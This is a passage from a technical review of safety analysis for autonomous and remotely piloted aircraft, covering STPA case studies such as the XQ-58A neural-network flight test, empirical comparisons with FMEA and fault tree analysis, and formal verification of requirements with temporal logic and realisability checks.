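The remote operator could prevent this by ordering a forced landing, so failing to give that order is also an unsafe control action. Bowers and Thomas also explain how this failure could happen. The operator can see that fuel is low and has received a report that the surface crosswind is acceptable, but the aircraft does not send the operator its own crosswind figure. With this information, the operator would expect the aircraft to land and have no reason to intervene until it is already climbing away.

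The operator may then request another landing, and the aircraft will abort again for the same reason. Each approach uses 150 kilograms of fuel, so four more attempts would leave 100 kilograms, which is not enough for a fifth.

Bowers and Thomas trace the problem to several flaws in the software, the displays and the procedures. The software aborts before it can take a reading at a lower altitude. It also weighs crosswind against low fuel as if conditions would not change. The operator gets no warning before the abort, and the confirmation that the aircraft will land is misleading because it ignores crosswind. If the designers fixed only the sideslip assumption, the operator still could not foresee an abort with another cause.

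Analysts also have to consider correct commands that do not have the intended effect. For example, the abort command might come in time, but the engine might respond too slowly for the aircraft to clear the ship.

### From a scenario to a test

The crosswind requirement from the operational model did not specify where the crosswind mattered, so a designer could reasonably have used sideslip at altitude. If the simulator applied the same wind at every height, the faulty aircraft would have passed the test.

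The team turns the unsafe control action into a constraint on the controller: the aircraft must not abort for crosswind when its fuel is too low. It then replaces "too low" with a number and decides on any exceptions. If the operators would rather land in a strong wind than risk running out of fuel, the requirement could be "with less than 800 kilograms of fuel on board, do not abort for crosswind". A tester can start an approach with 700 kilograms of fuel and a crosswind of 12 knots over the deck, and check that the aircraft lands. It should still abort if the deck is foul.

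That requirement deals with the unsafe action directly. The loss scenarios lead to others, which deal with its causes:

| Cause | Draft requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The software infers the crosswind from sideslip at altitude | Base any crosswind abort on the wind over the deck, using a report no more than two seconds old | With ample fuel, simulate 14 knots at 200 metres and 7 at the deck. The aircraft should land. Swap the two values, and it should abort |
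| The software aborts at the first high reading | Do not abort for crosswind while there is still time to take another reading and climb away safely | Start with 14 knots over the deck and reduce it to 7 before the last safe moment to abort. The aircraft should land |
| The operator cannot see the aircraft's figure for crosswind | Show the operator that figure, with a warning if it is likely to cause an abort | Pause a simulated approach just before the decision. Operators should be able to say whether the aircraft will abort |

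The last test needs people in it. A team that analysed only the software would probably not have written it.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with machine-learning components. All 31 produced requirements, but only four produced test cases. Part of this work can be automated. In a doctoral thesis, Abdulkhaleq developed an algorithm that translates unsafe software scenarios into constraints in temporal logic (a formal notation for statements about what must always or eventually be true) and a way to generate test cases from the results.

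In flight testing, STPA can also change how people run the test. McCafferty and Bumgardner traced the flaps problem to an operator who did not realise how slowly the aircraft was flying, because the display was wrong or did not mark the stall speed. They sorted their remedies into design recommendations, training, checklist items, general procedures and checks that a function works. The design was already fixed, so they concentrated on the commands the test team could influence.

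### A neural-network wingman

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger analysis of a system that includes machine learning. It covers a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour through training, steers a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman stands in for an uncrewed aircraft but carries a safety pilot. A runtime assurance monitor adjusts the network's commands when they would bring the two aircraft too close together or take the wingman outside its permitted airspace, the geofence. A separate envelope monitor hands control to the safety pilot if the wingman exceeds limits on, for example, speed, roll or load.

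Hobbs and colleagues listed five kinds of loss and six hazards, and inverted each hazard to get a constraint. Two constraints apply most directly to the runtime assurance monitor. The aircraft must keep a minimum distance from other aircraft and objects, and it must not leave the allowable airspace. They wrote the distance between the wingman (W) and the lead (L) as a formula, using their positions east (E), north (N) and up (U):

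√[(E<sub>W</sub> − E<sub>L</sub>)² + (N<sub>W</sub> − N<sub>L</sub>)² + (U<sub>W</sub> − U<sub>L</sub>)²] ≥ minimum safe distance

A wingman can satisfy this formula while closing too fast to avoid violating it a moment later. The monitor therefore has to act while the aircraft can still recover.

The control structure shows where the monitor's own commands go. They pass to a selector, which sends either those commands or the safety pilot's to the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues then examined how the monitor could cause the hazards that it was meant to prevent. These are four of the resulting chains:

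| Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Requirement on the system |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor sends a command that breaks the separation or geofence limit | The aircraft is flying at an angle outside the range for which the monitor's designers planned | Provide protection over the entire range that the envelope monitor permits |
| The monitor sends a command that breaks the separation or geofence limit | It sends a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots | Use the units and format that the selector expects |
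| The monitor sends its command too late | The calculation takes longer than the time slot allows | Finish the calculation within a portion of the time slot |
| The monitor sends no command when one is necessary | The crew switch it off, then on again when the aircraft is already too close or outside the geofence | Check for a violation and alert the crew before they switch it on again |

All of these can happen while the neural network behaves normally. In one of the chains that do involve the network, it gives dangerous commands because it was trained without the safety constraints. The resulting requirement is to either penalise such behaviour or use the monitor during training. The analysis also showed that the diagram lacked several signals, including one to show the pilot and test engineer what the network was doing and whether it had a fault.

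The requirements specify what to cover, but many are still too vague to test. One limits the calculation to "a portion" of its time slot without saying how much, and another says the signal to the aircraft must be "as reliable as practical". A tester could check a limit of, for example, 60% of a 20-millisecond slot. Hobbs and colleagues say the requirements are at an early research stage, and they leave the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to the design process.

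Another limitation is that many of the requirements rely on the safety pilot. The monitor should alert the pilot if it cannot find a safe command, and the selector should give the pilot control if it has a fault. The wake of the lead aircraft can make the wingman lose control, but the monitor has no information about it, so the pilot has to watch for it. Relying on the pilot is sensible for a flight test, which is all the study covers, but a wingman with nobody on board would need a different solution in each case.

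### Several controllers at once

Standard STPA examines one control action at a time, so analysts may miss two that are each reasonable but dangerous together. On the carrier, the remote operator sees that fuel is low and orders a forced landing. At the same moment, the landing officer sees someone walk onto the deck and orders an abort. The aircraft needs a rule for which order to follow. Another risk is that neither person acts because each expects the other to.

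*Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017) adds steps to STPA for examining how separate decision-makers depend on one another. Analysts work through four kinds of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs, including authority, communication, predictability and a common understanding of the situation. One of Johnson's two case studies examined how uncrewed aircraft are introduced into military and civil flight operations.

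*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies Johnson's extension to a Norwegian course that trains and certifies drone operators. The trainees controlled up to three drones and alternated between running the mission and looking after the vehicles. When they switched roles, they sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, which delayed tasks even though the drones were flying as designed. Stensrud and colleagues proposed that the interface should make clear who has authority to command, and that training should cover the difference between orders and suggestions. They report that adding clearer authority cues to the simulator scenarios improved individual and team situational awareness, but their evidence is observational and centres on two sessions held on the same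 day.

Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, addressed the problem of combinations more directly with an extension called STPA-Teaming. It covers gaps and overlaps in authority, transfers of authority between controllers, and mismatches over who holds it. An earlier presentation, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi's *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (2023), shows how the analysis works. If two controllers can each give two commands, there are 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, combinations, because each of the four commands may or may not be given. Analysts decide in which contexts each combination would lead to a hazard, then consider the order in which commands start and end.

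Suppose the Navy let both the landing officer and the remote operator order either an abort or a landing. Each of these four orders can be given or not, which makes 16 combinations. In one, neither person gives an order, which is dangerous when fuel is low and the aircraft is about to abort. In another, the officer orders an abort while the operator orders a landing. Examining the sequence of events would also reveal a handover in which the operator gives up control before the officer takes it.

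The number of combinations doubles with every extra command, so a third controller with the same two commands would raise the number to 64. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to keep this growth manageable and automate part of the search. People still have to judge which combinations are dangerous and why they might occur.

### What the results do not include

STPA does not produce probabilities. The low-fuel scenario shows how the aircraft could abort wrongly, but not whether that would happen once in ten landings or once in a million. Analysts can rank their findings by importance, because they trace each one to a loss and stakeholders can rank the losses, but they need more data to rank them by likelihood. The Department of Defense notes that the method does not directly output risk in terms of probability and severity, although a team can add a risk assessment to the results.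 For the landing, that would mean measuring how often the wind at 200 metres differs enough from the wind over the deck to cause a wrong abort.

STPA does not prove that the list of hazards is complete. Leveson and Thomas expect teams to revise the list as later steps reveal more hazards. McCafferty and Bumgardner began with five hazards and later added two: failure to collect the test data, and exposure of people to high electrical power, radio-frequency radiation or moving propellers. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* leaves open whether STPA can deal with the unexpected behaviour that emerges when several independent systems work together.

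The four types of unsafe control action make omissions less likely, because analysts have to consider each type for every command. But they can do this only for commands that are in the diagram. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) also proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check them for gaps. This structure can help people notice an empty category, but they still have to think of what belongs in it. STPA might lead a team to the turning ship that the operational model left out, because the team has to explain how the aircraft could have the wrong crosswind figure. Somebody would still have to realise that the ship could turn just after sending its report.

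The results therefore depend on who takes part, and the Department of Defense warns that their quality may vary widely with the team's knowledge of STPA and the involvement of experts on the system. The results also depend on what the team leaves out. McCafferty and Bumgardner had limited time and money, so they considered only scenarios in which a controller gives an unsafe command, and left out those in which the aircraft fails to carry out a correct command. They also left out unsafe actions that required several failures or another unsafe action to happen first.

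When a system uses machine learning, the most important omission from the analysis may be the training. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 studies and found that 29 modelled only the system in operation, although a fault may come from the data or from how the developers trained the model. Qi and colleagues propose extending the control structure to cover the data and the training. For example, the landing software might have learned to estimate crosswind from flights in which the wind was the same at every height. An analysis of the aircraft in operation could show that the estimate was wrong near the ship, but to find out why, the analysts would have to include the people who chose the training flights.

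## Does STPA find problems that other methods miss?

In the published cases, teams that ran STPA after a system had passed its ordinary safety reviews nearly always found new problems, some of them serious. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to STPA itself. A fair trial would give two equally skilled teams the same system and the same number of hours, have only one team use STPA, and compare both teams' findings with faults that neither team knew about. Several studies meet some of these conditions, but none clearly meets them all.

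### An aircraft flown by a neural network

The most relevant case for autonomous systems is the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. In July 2023 the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew it with a neural network at the controls, which Bowers and Thomas describe as a first for the Pentagon's largest class of drone. The network had learned to fly in simulation through deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. It controlled the throttle, the rate of roll, and how hard the aircraft pulled up or pushed down. The aircraft and the network came from separate programmes.

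The test team relied on three layers of protection. The aircraft's own computer clipped each of the network's commands to a permitted range, and switched the network off if speed or altitude went out of bounds. The network had been trained in simulation to stay within its limits and would disable itself if it broke them. The remote pilot could also disable it at any time, and the test procedures set out when to do so.

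The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety assessments when the STPA work began. The team spent four days on the aircraft alone, five days on the aircraft with the network, and two days on the network in more detail. The first two sessions included training. The analysts assumed that the network could give any command at any time, rather than trying to predict what it would do, and asked whether the protections would be adequate.

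The command limiters would not always prevent dangerous manoeuvres. Each one checked a single command, so the network could combine a roll and a pull that were each acceptable but dangerous together. The limiters also ignored earlier commands, so the network could rock the aircraft from side to side with growing force, and they would step in only when one command was too large. Bowers and Thomas recommended adding a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres.

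The automatic shut-off had speed and altitude bounds that were difficult to change. A test team usually starts with a narrow operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft is approved to act, and widens it as results come in. The shut-off could not easily enforce the narrower range, and the team could not test it without flying the aircraft to the real limits. With adjustable bounds, they could have set an artificial floor at a safe height and checked that the network switched off there.

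The remote pilot's display was also misleading. It showed when the aircraft was in "autonomy mode", but the network was not always flying in that mode, and the pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing. According to the abstract of the full paper, reproduced in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, confusion over who was in control could have been catastrophic.

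A fourth finding in the abstract was that a scripted manoeuvre, meant to make it safe to hand the aircraft back to the pilot, introduced unforeseen risks. The manoeuvre levelled the wings and nose, held the current speed and then gave the pilot control. Its inputs in the control diagram were the aircraft's own speed, height, load and attitude, so it would presumably have levelled off the same way even if the crewed chase plane was in its path.

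The team found 50 further safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures, according to the Department of Defense. They changed procedures because the design was already fixed. During design, an engineer might change the software to block a dangerous combination of roll and pull, but a test team that cannot change it has to forbid tests where the combination might occur or ask the pilot to watch for it and react in time. Bowers and Thomas call some of these fixes "band-aids" and describe procedural changes in general as heavy-handed. They recommend doing STPA during design. Hobbs and colleagues did this with their hypothetical wingman, so their findings could become requirements before anyone built it.

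### A second look or a better method?

The STPA analysis of the XQ-58A found 50 new issues, but it had no comparison group. The team spent eleven days on an aircraft that others had already reviewed, and any method might have found some of those issues given eleven more days. The Department of Defense does not say how many issues the earlier reviews found, so readers cannot tell whether STPA added a tenth to the list or doubled it.

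The content of the findings is better evidence than their number. The limiters worked as their designers intended, and an analyst who asks how a limiter could fail will probably not notice that a working limiter lets a dangerous command through. STPA makes analysts look for such cases.

McCafferty and Bumgardner found the same display problem when they analysed their scale model of an A320. An indicator showed whether the guidance computer was healthy and able to take control, but not whether it had taken control, so the operator could not tell whether the computer was flying the aircraft. The team could not redesign the system either, so their remedy was a rule that the operator should switch over from manual control and expect the computer not to respond. They had read about the XQ-58A, so the two findings may not be fully independent, although they came from different teams and aircraft.

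McCafferty and Bumgardner set out to compare STPA with the test hazard analysis that flight testers normally use. They concluded that STPA was likely to identify more risks and produce more comprehensive remedies, but they gave no side-by-side count. Some of their results would be obvious to any pilot, such as a checklist item for lowering the landing gear on approach. They also found it difficult to identify specific hardware and software failures with STPA, and relied on an existing component failure analysis for that part of the work. They could not use STPA to determine whether the designers had chosen the right batteries, but it led to a discussion about how much spare capacity the flights would need.

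Part of the benefit came from getting the team to talk. Everyone on it insisted that rolling the aircraft did not move its flaps. After they went through the documentation together, the engineer who had programmed the controller acknowledged that the code contained a command to move the flaps during a roll, but that it had been disabled. McCafferty and Bumgardner consider this shared understanding of the system one of the main products of the analysis. A different method might also have produced it if the same people had spent as long working together.

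### Comparisons with hidden faults

A comparison of methods is stronger when analysts don't learn the real faults until they have finished, because they can find almost any flaw once they know about the accident. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes one such exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and summarises several earlier ones.

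About 20 specialists took part, from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the United Nations' civil aviation body and NASA. More than 80% had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard process. They then compared their findings with the accepted conclusions, before seeing the faults and incidents that had emerged in service. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the participants found real flaws in design, requirements and operation that professional teams had overlooked.

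This is a good design, but the published results do not make full use of it. Thomas and Van Houdt do not say how many flaws the participants found, how many known flaws they missed, or how many of their warnings matched nothing that ever happened. Most of the results are answers to a survey. More than two thirds of respondents agreed on every question, and all thought STPA was a stronger way to identify assumptions about people and automation. These opinions carry some weight because the respondents are experienced, but they do not measure how well the method performs.

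Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX's automation more reliably than current practice. They answered after they had discussed the accidents and knew what had gone wrong, though some had missed part of the discussion.

About 70 other FAA staff had given similarly favourable opinions at the end of three internal classes in earlier years. The comments included a few doubts. One person wrote that a regulator would not use the process directly on a project, although it was helpful to know about.

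Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge most of the limitations. The participants were experts who were available, they did not speak for their agencies, and they could skip questions. They worked on short projects, and nobody applied STPA to a complete certification programme. Thomas also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson and worked on the XQ-58A study, and Van Houdt was one of the evaluation's sponsors at the FAA. The agency reissued the report in May 2025, but only to add a missing code to a form.

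One of the earlier exercises, a 2020 comparison by Thomas, is closer to a fair trial. It compared STPA with two older, failure-based methods, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Separate teams of professionals each applied one method to the same cooling system, which had automatic controls and human operators. None of them knew about past incidents in the real system. Only the professionals using STPA found the critical flaws behind those incidents, including unsafe automation and mistaken assumptions about what the operators would do. The comparison used only one system, and the summary does not give the number of teams, the hours they spent or the number of false warnings.

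In 2014, Rolls-Royce engineers applied STPA to an engine control system that had already passed its safety reviews and two years of flight testing. They found 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour and had to make several late changes to the design. Meanwhile, other aircraft received control systems with the same purpose, which the FAA approved without STPA. One of these later shut down both engines unexpectedly in service. Nobody acted on the event, and a second double shutdown followed. The corrections made afterwards included new procedures, new requirements and a software change. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, they matched those the STPA team had proposed years before.

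This is some of the best evidence for STPA, because hindsight cannot explain predictions that were already written down. But the shutdowns happened in systems that were only similar to the one Rolls-Royce had analysed, and Thomas himself matched the predictions to the events. A list of 30 causes also gives many chances to find a match. The comparison could be more convincing if an independent reviewer did the matching without knowing which predictions came from STPA.

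Johnson made a different comparison in 2017, using an uncrewed aircraft that detects and avoids other aircraft. One expert team used STPA with Johnson's additions for coordination. Another used functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list an aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed. The functional hazard assessment covered none of the scenarios in five of Johnson's nine categories of unsafe coordination. These five contained about 45% of the known scenarios. In the other four categories, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had found. If both percentages refer to the same set of scenarios, the functional hazard assessment found about a quarter of them (45% of the remaining 55%).

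But Johnson designed both the extension and the nine categories, and a method built to find a certain kind of problem should find more of that kind than one built for something else. The result shows that the standard assessment leaves a large gap in coordination, but not what STPA would have missed if the test had covered every kind of hazard.

Engineers at Bell found a possible reason for this gap when they used STPA alongside the standard processes for a new helicopter that could fly with or without a pilot. They had planned to copy STPA's findings into the existing hazard assessment, but its standard format had no place for some of the kinds of cause STPA had found. An analyst using that format could have thought of the same problems and had nowhere to record them.

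Thomas and Van Houdt list 60 published uses of STPA in aviation, including those by Rolls-Royce, Bell and Johnson. Nearly all are favourable, and many come from workshops on STPA. A company that learned nothing from the method would have little reason to give a talk about it. Participants in the FAA exercise noted that companies may also withhold successes, because disclosing a new hazard found with a method that regulators do not require might delay certification. The published record therefore probably omits some failures and some successes, and nobody can use it to work out how often STPA helps.

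### The Stuttgart experiment

In the published experiment with the clearest controls, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Sixteen were master's students and five were in the last year of a bachelor's degree. They had some background in software for embedded systems but little experience of safety analysis.

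Each group used all three methods, each on a different system. From simplest to most complex, the systems were a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Across the groups, each method was used once on each system. The students had two hours of training in each method and then up to two hours to produce a common list of software safety requirements. They did not know the researchers' hypotheses.

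| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70.0% | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness and the extra time STPA took were both statistically significant. The students took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA but reported 36% more requirements, so they found slightly more per hour. They took 32% longer with STPA than with fault tree analysis and reported 92% more requirements. They used almost all of the two hours with STPA, so the time limit may have kept them from finding more. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy the students found them to understand or use.

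Although 21 students took part, the results for effectiveness come from nine group reports, three for each method. One unusually talkative or well-organised group could have shifted a method's average. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner accept that the small number of participants and the use of students make the results difficult to generalise.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the measure in the first row of the table "recall", which usually means the share of the correct answers that somebody finds. Here the total was the requirements the groups reported with the three methods. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if each requirement counted towards only one method. Either no two methods produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or duplicates were counted separately. The measure therefore shows which method produced the longest list, but not how many of STPA's requirements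 the other methods missed.

A longer list of requirements may also be worse. For the carrier landing, one student might write "with low fuel, do not abort for crosswind", and another "with low fuel, always land". Each would count as one requirement, although the second would make the aircraft land even with people on the deck. A student could raise the count by splitting one requirement into three. To measure correctness, the researchers would have needed experts to judge each requirement without knowing which method produced it, or a set of known faults to check the lists against.

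The types of requirement are more informative, because a group could not raise its coverage by repeating itself. By this measure, STPA's lead over FMEA was small. The researchers took the types, such as a missing input or missing feedback, partly from a NASA guide and partly from a classification by Leveson, who developed STPA. That could favour STPA, which looks for those flaws. Even so, the students covered only 70% of the types with STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define the total as the types that the three methods covered together, so the other two methods must have found some types that STPA missed.

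### A comparison that found little difference

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, were less favourable to STPA, concluding that the two methods delivered similar results. They studied a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. STPA ought to do well on such a system because it has separate controllers for collisions, brakes and engine torque, whose commands could conflict or arrive at the wrong time.

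This may be partly because they applied FMEA to software as well as hardware, and considered causes such as interface errors, faulty signals between hardware and software, security breaches and missed deadlines. One failure was unintended braking caused by a defect in the software that determined the brake pressure. FMEA used in this way covers much more than broken parts, so some of STPA's advantage in other studies may come from comparing it with a narrower use of the older methods.

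The study is no more decisive than the favourable ones, because it covers one system and makes a qualitative comparison. The STPA results also came from an earlier study by Sulaman and others, so the FMEA analysts could have benefited from them. The study still makes it hard to argue that STPA always finds more problems. STPA's clearest successes, on the XQ-58A and the scale model, involved a remote pilot who had to hand control back and forth, and this system had no such pilot.

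### How much time and skill it takes

Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, with the test team, operators and system experts all present. The XQ-58A team took eleven days, including training. If ten people had attended throughout, the work would have taken 110 person-days, or about two for each new issue. That effort is small compared with the loss of an aircraft, but it is a lot to ask of a test squadron in the weeks before a first flight.

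McCafferty and Bumgardner spent about 10 to 15 hours reading and watching tutorials before they felt comfortable with STPA. They report that their analysis then took significantly longer than an ordinary test hazard analysis, but they expect later ones to be much faster. The defence company L3Harris, however, reported in 2020 that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than standard techniques. Both reports can be true because an analysis can take longer in total and still produce more findings per hour, as in Stuttgart. But L3Harris's sixfold figure is far from the Stuttgart result, and Thomas and Van Houdt's summary does not explain how L3Harris measured it.

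An experienced leader is the harder resource to find. Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA team should include a qualified facilitator, typically with years of experience on large projects, and that success is limited without one. L3Harris had trouble with training when it lacked expert instructors. The FAA had too few staff with experience of the method and no specific criteria for judging an STPA analysis that a manufacturer might submit.

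This reliance on skill is an objection to the method and also makes it harder to test. If an STPA team finds nothing new, a supporter can always reply that the facilitator was not good enough, so a fair trial would have to define in advance who counts as qualified. The Stuttgart students produced the longest lists with STPA after two hours of training. Either beginners can use STPA better than its teachers suppose, or the length of the list is a poor measure of the quality of the analysis.

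Thomas reported in 2023 that other practitioners with standard STPA training had analysed the Rolls-Royce engine control system and consistently found its flaws, while teams using the standard aircraft processes overlooked them. This suggests that STPA's success does not depend on one gifted analyst. Someone outside the group that teaches STPA would still need to repeat the result with a system whose flaws are less well known among STPA practitioners.

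### Deciding which results matter

Every problem that STPA finds has to be dealt with, and there can be many. McCafferty and Bumgardner identified 73 unsafe control actions for a small remotely piloted aircraft, even after narrowing the scope. Most had more than one possible cause, and each cause needed a remedy. A programme with a larger aircraft and several autonomous functions could expect many more, and would have to decide which to fix first.

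One way to choose is to score each result. A 2023 guide from the Finnish research organisation VTT uses a "risk priority number" to pick out the most critical results. Engineers have long used this number in FMEA, usually calculating it by multiplying ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Sulaman and colleagues use five-point scales, so their scores range from 1 to 125.

Multiplying the ratings can hide important differences. Suppose the team for the carrier landing rates a wrong abort at low fuel as 5 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, which gives 20. A flickering display might score 2, 5 and 2, which also gives 20. Few people would treat a lost aircraft and a flickering display as equally urgent. The likelihood rating is also a guess unless the team has data.

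McCafferty and Bumgardner saw an advantage in leaving probabilities out, because it forced them to take every unsafe action seriously. They had to ask when an operator might do something, rather than say that an operator never would. Many actions that looked foolish made sense once they imagined a pilot with a misleading display. If the team had ranked the actions by likelihood at the start, it might have discarded those ones before asking when an operator might take them.

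It therefore seems sensible to rank the results only after the team has written the loss scenarios, and to keep severity separate from the other ratings. The team could first deal with anything that might kill someone or destroy the aircraft, and use likelihood only to order the rest. It could also look for remedies that cover several scenarios. On the XQ-58A, a clear indication of who was in control would have helped with every scenario involving confusion over the handover.

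### Help from language models

Much of STPA is working through a grid of commands and contexts and writing the results in a fixed form, which a language model can speed up. Martins, da Silva and colleagues, in *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, propose an AI-driven pipeline to support STPA in aviation. Such a tool could suggest losses and hazards from a concept of operations for people to review, or draft unsafe control actions from a finished diagram.

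This would make long lists easy to produce, so the length of a list would mean even less than it did in Stuttgart. Reviewers would also have more to sort, and would need to know the system well enough to recognise plausible suggestions that are wrong. A model may help an inexperienced team produce an analysis that looks complete without helping the team notice what is missing.

The model would also be limited by what it could read. On the scale aircraft, the engineer who had programmed the controller settled the question about the flaps by telling the others that the command was disabled. A model that had only the design documents would probably have missed this. If the team leaves the control diagram to the model as well, team members lose the discussions through which they correct each other's ideas of how the system works.

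Checking whether such tools find known faults would be a better test than counting the unsafe control actions they generate. Researchers could give a model the design of a real system, withhold its incident history, and count the faults it finds and the false warnings it raises. The incidents would have to be unpublished, since published accident reports may be in the model's training data.

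## What can formal verification prove about an autonomous system?

A proof can cover every sequence of events that a model allows, including those that nobody thought to try, whereas a test shows only how a system behaved on one occasion. To produce a proof, a team rewrites an English requirement as a formula, models the system in a form that software can analyse, and uses a tool to check the model against the formula. For the carrier landing, a proof could guarantee that the aircraft never leaves for the airfield with too little fuel, however many approaches it has aborted. The guarantee is useful only if the formula expresses what the operators wanted and the model matches the aircraft.

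### From a sentence to a formula

The formulas are in temporal logic, which treats a run of the system as a series of steps. The operator G ("always") means that something is true now and at every later step. F ("eventually") means that it is true now or at some later step. With an arrow for "if ... then", the crosswind requirement becomes:

G (crosswind > 10 → abort)

A requirement that every abort must lead to a landing or a diversion uses both operators:

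G (abort → F (landed or diverted))

One recorded approach can disprove the first formula, but no finite test can disprove the second, because the aircraft might still land after the test ends. Testers therefore need a deadline, such as "within 60 minutes".

The position of the brackets in a formal requirement also matters. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, point out that "always (if x then y)" differs from "if x, then always y". If an engineer wrote the crosswind requirement the second way, an aircraft that met strong wind at the first step would have to keep aborting forever.

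Engineers can avoid writing formulas by hand. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts a restricted form of English and generates the formula. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, describe its fields: the scope (usually a mode of operation), the condition, the component, the timing and the response. Only the component, the response and the word "shall" are compulsory. The crosswind requirement could be:

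in final_approach whenever crosswind > 10 Aircraft shall immediately satisfy abort

In simplified form, the formula is G ((final_approach and crosswind > 10) → abort). If the engineer leaves out "immediately", FRET defaults to "eventually", and the aircraft could meet the requirement by aborting at the last moment of the approach, too late to climb clear of the ship.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) describes a similar tool called SpeAR, which turns "while the sensor is off, the pump shall be on" into a sentence built from "while" and "always". The laboratory applied SpeAR's sentence patterns to 90% of the requirements for a system that automatically stops aircraft from hitting the ground.

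The translation forces people to make decisions that the English left open. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, formalised 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress, and needed about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot to do so. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. Both figures came from the expert's laboratory experience. Writing down the second figure lets anyone question whether missing up to one potential collision in ten is acceptable.

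The 146 requirements produced 117 distinct formulas, partly because different hazards had led to the same requirement. Translating the requirements into formulas also lost some meaning. Under one requirement, the robot had to listen for the user while it was speaking, and under another, it had to stop speaking when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which covers only what happens after the robot has detected speech.

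A formula can also be weaker than it looks. Chakraborty and colleagues translated "upon loss of user tracking, the robot shall stop its motion" using FRET's keyword "upon", which refers to the step at which the condition becomes true. The formula therefore requires the robot to be still at that step, but lets it move again one step later while it still cannot track the user. "Whenever" would have required the robot to be still at every step at which it cannot track the user.

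Some requirements cannot be translated exactly into formal properties. One requirement in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) was that an aircraft remain easy enough to fly after a failure, as judged on a pilot rating scale. The paper replaces it with precise properties, such as a limit on the average signal sent to each actuator. An aircraft that exceeds the limit may be hard to fly, but staying within it does not guarantee that the aircraft is easy to fly.

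### Rules that no aircraft could follow

Suppose the carrier programme has two rules, "always abort when the crosswind exceeds the limit" and "never abort when fuel is below the reserve":

G (crosswind > 10 → abort)

G (fuel < 800 → not abort)

Many runs satisfy both rules, such as those in light wind with full tanks, where neither condition arises. The rules are therefore consistent, meaning that at least one possible run obeys both. But the aircraft cannot control the wind, and the operational model allows strong wind and low fuel to occur together. When they do, no software could follow both rules.

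A set of requirements is realisable if some system could satisfy it whatever the environment does. Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, define this through "viable" states. A state is viable if, for every input that the assumptions allow, the system has a response that obeys the requirements and leads to another viable state. In symbols, with A for the assumptions, R for the requirements, i for an input, and s and s′ for the present and next states:

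Viable(s) = for all i: if A(s, i), then there exists s′ such that R(s, i, s′) and Viable(s′)

The requirements are realisable if the system can start in a viable state. Realisability requires an acceptable response to every input, whereas a consistency check tests only whether some input has one.

Gacek and colleagues saw the difference in a graduate class. Six teams of four students wrote requirements for the parts of a microwave oven and used them to prove three safety properties of the whole oven. All six teams completed the proofs, but only one team's requirements could be implemented. Another team required the remaining cooking time to fall while the oven was cooking, and to stay the same when the keypad was enabled and nobody was pressing a button. These rules conflict if the oven is cooking with the keypad enabled and no button pressed. Any claim follows from contradictory premises,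 so the students' proofs succeeded partly because of their mistakes. An automatic consistency check had not caught the error.

Professional engineers make the same mistake. In the flight control system that Backes and colleagues studied, one rule set an actuator's gain (the multiplier on its signal) to 0 after the actuator command failed, and another set the gain to 1 after a data link failed. Neither the engineers who wrote the rules nor those who formalised them noticed that both failures could happen together. A realisability check revealed the conflict, and the experts resolved it by giving the 0 setting precedence.

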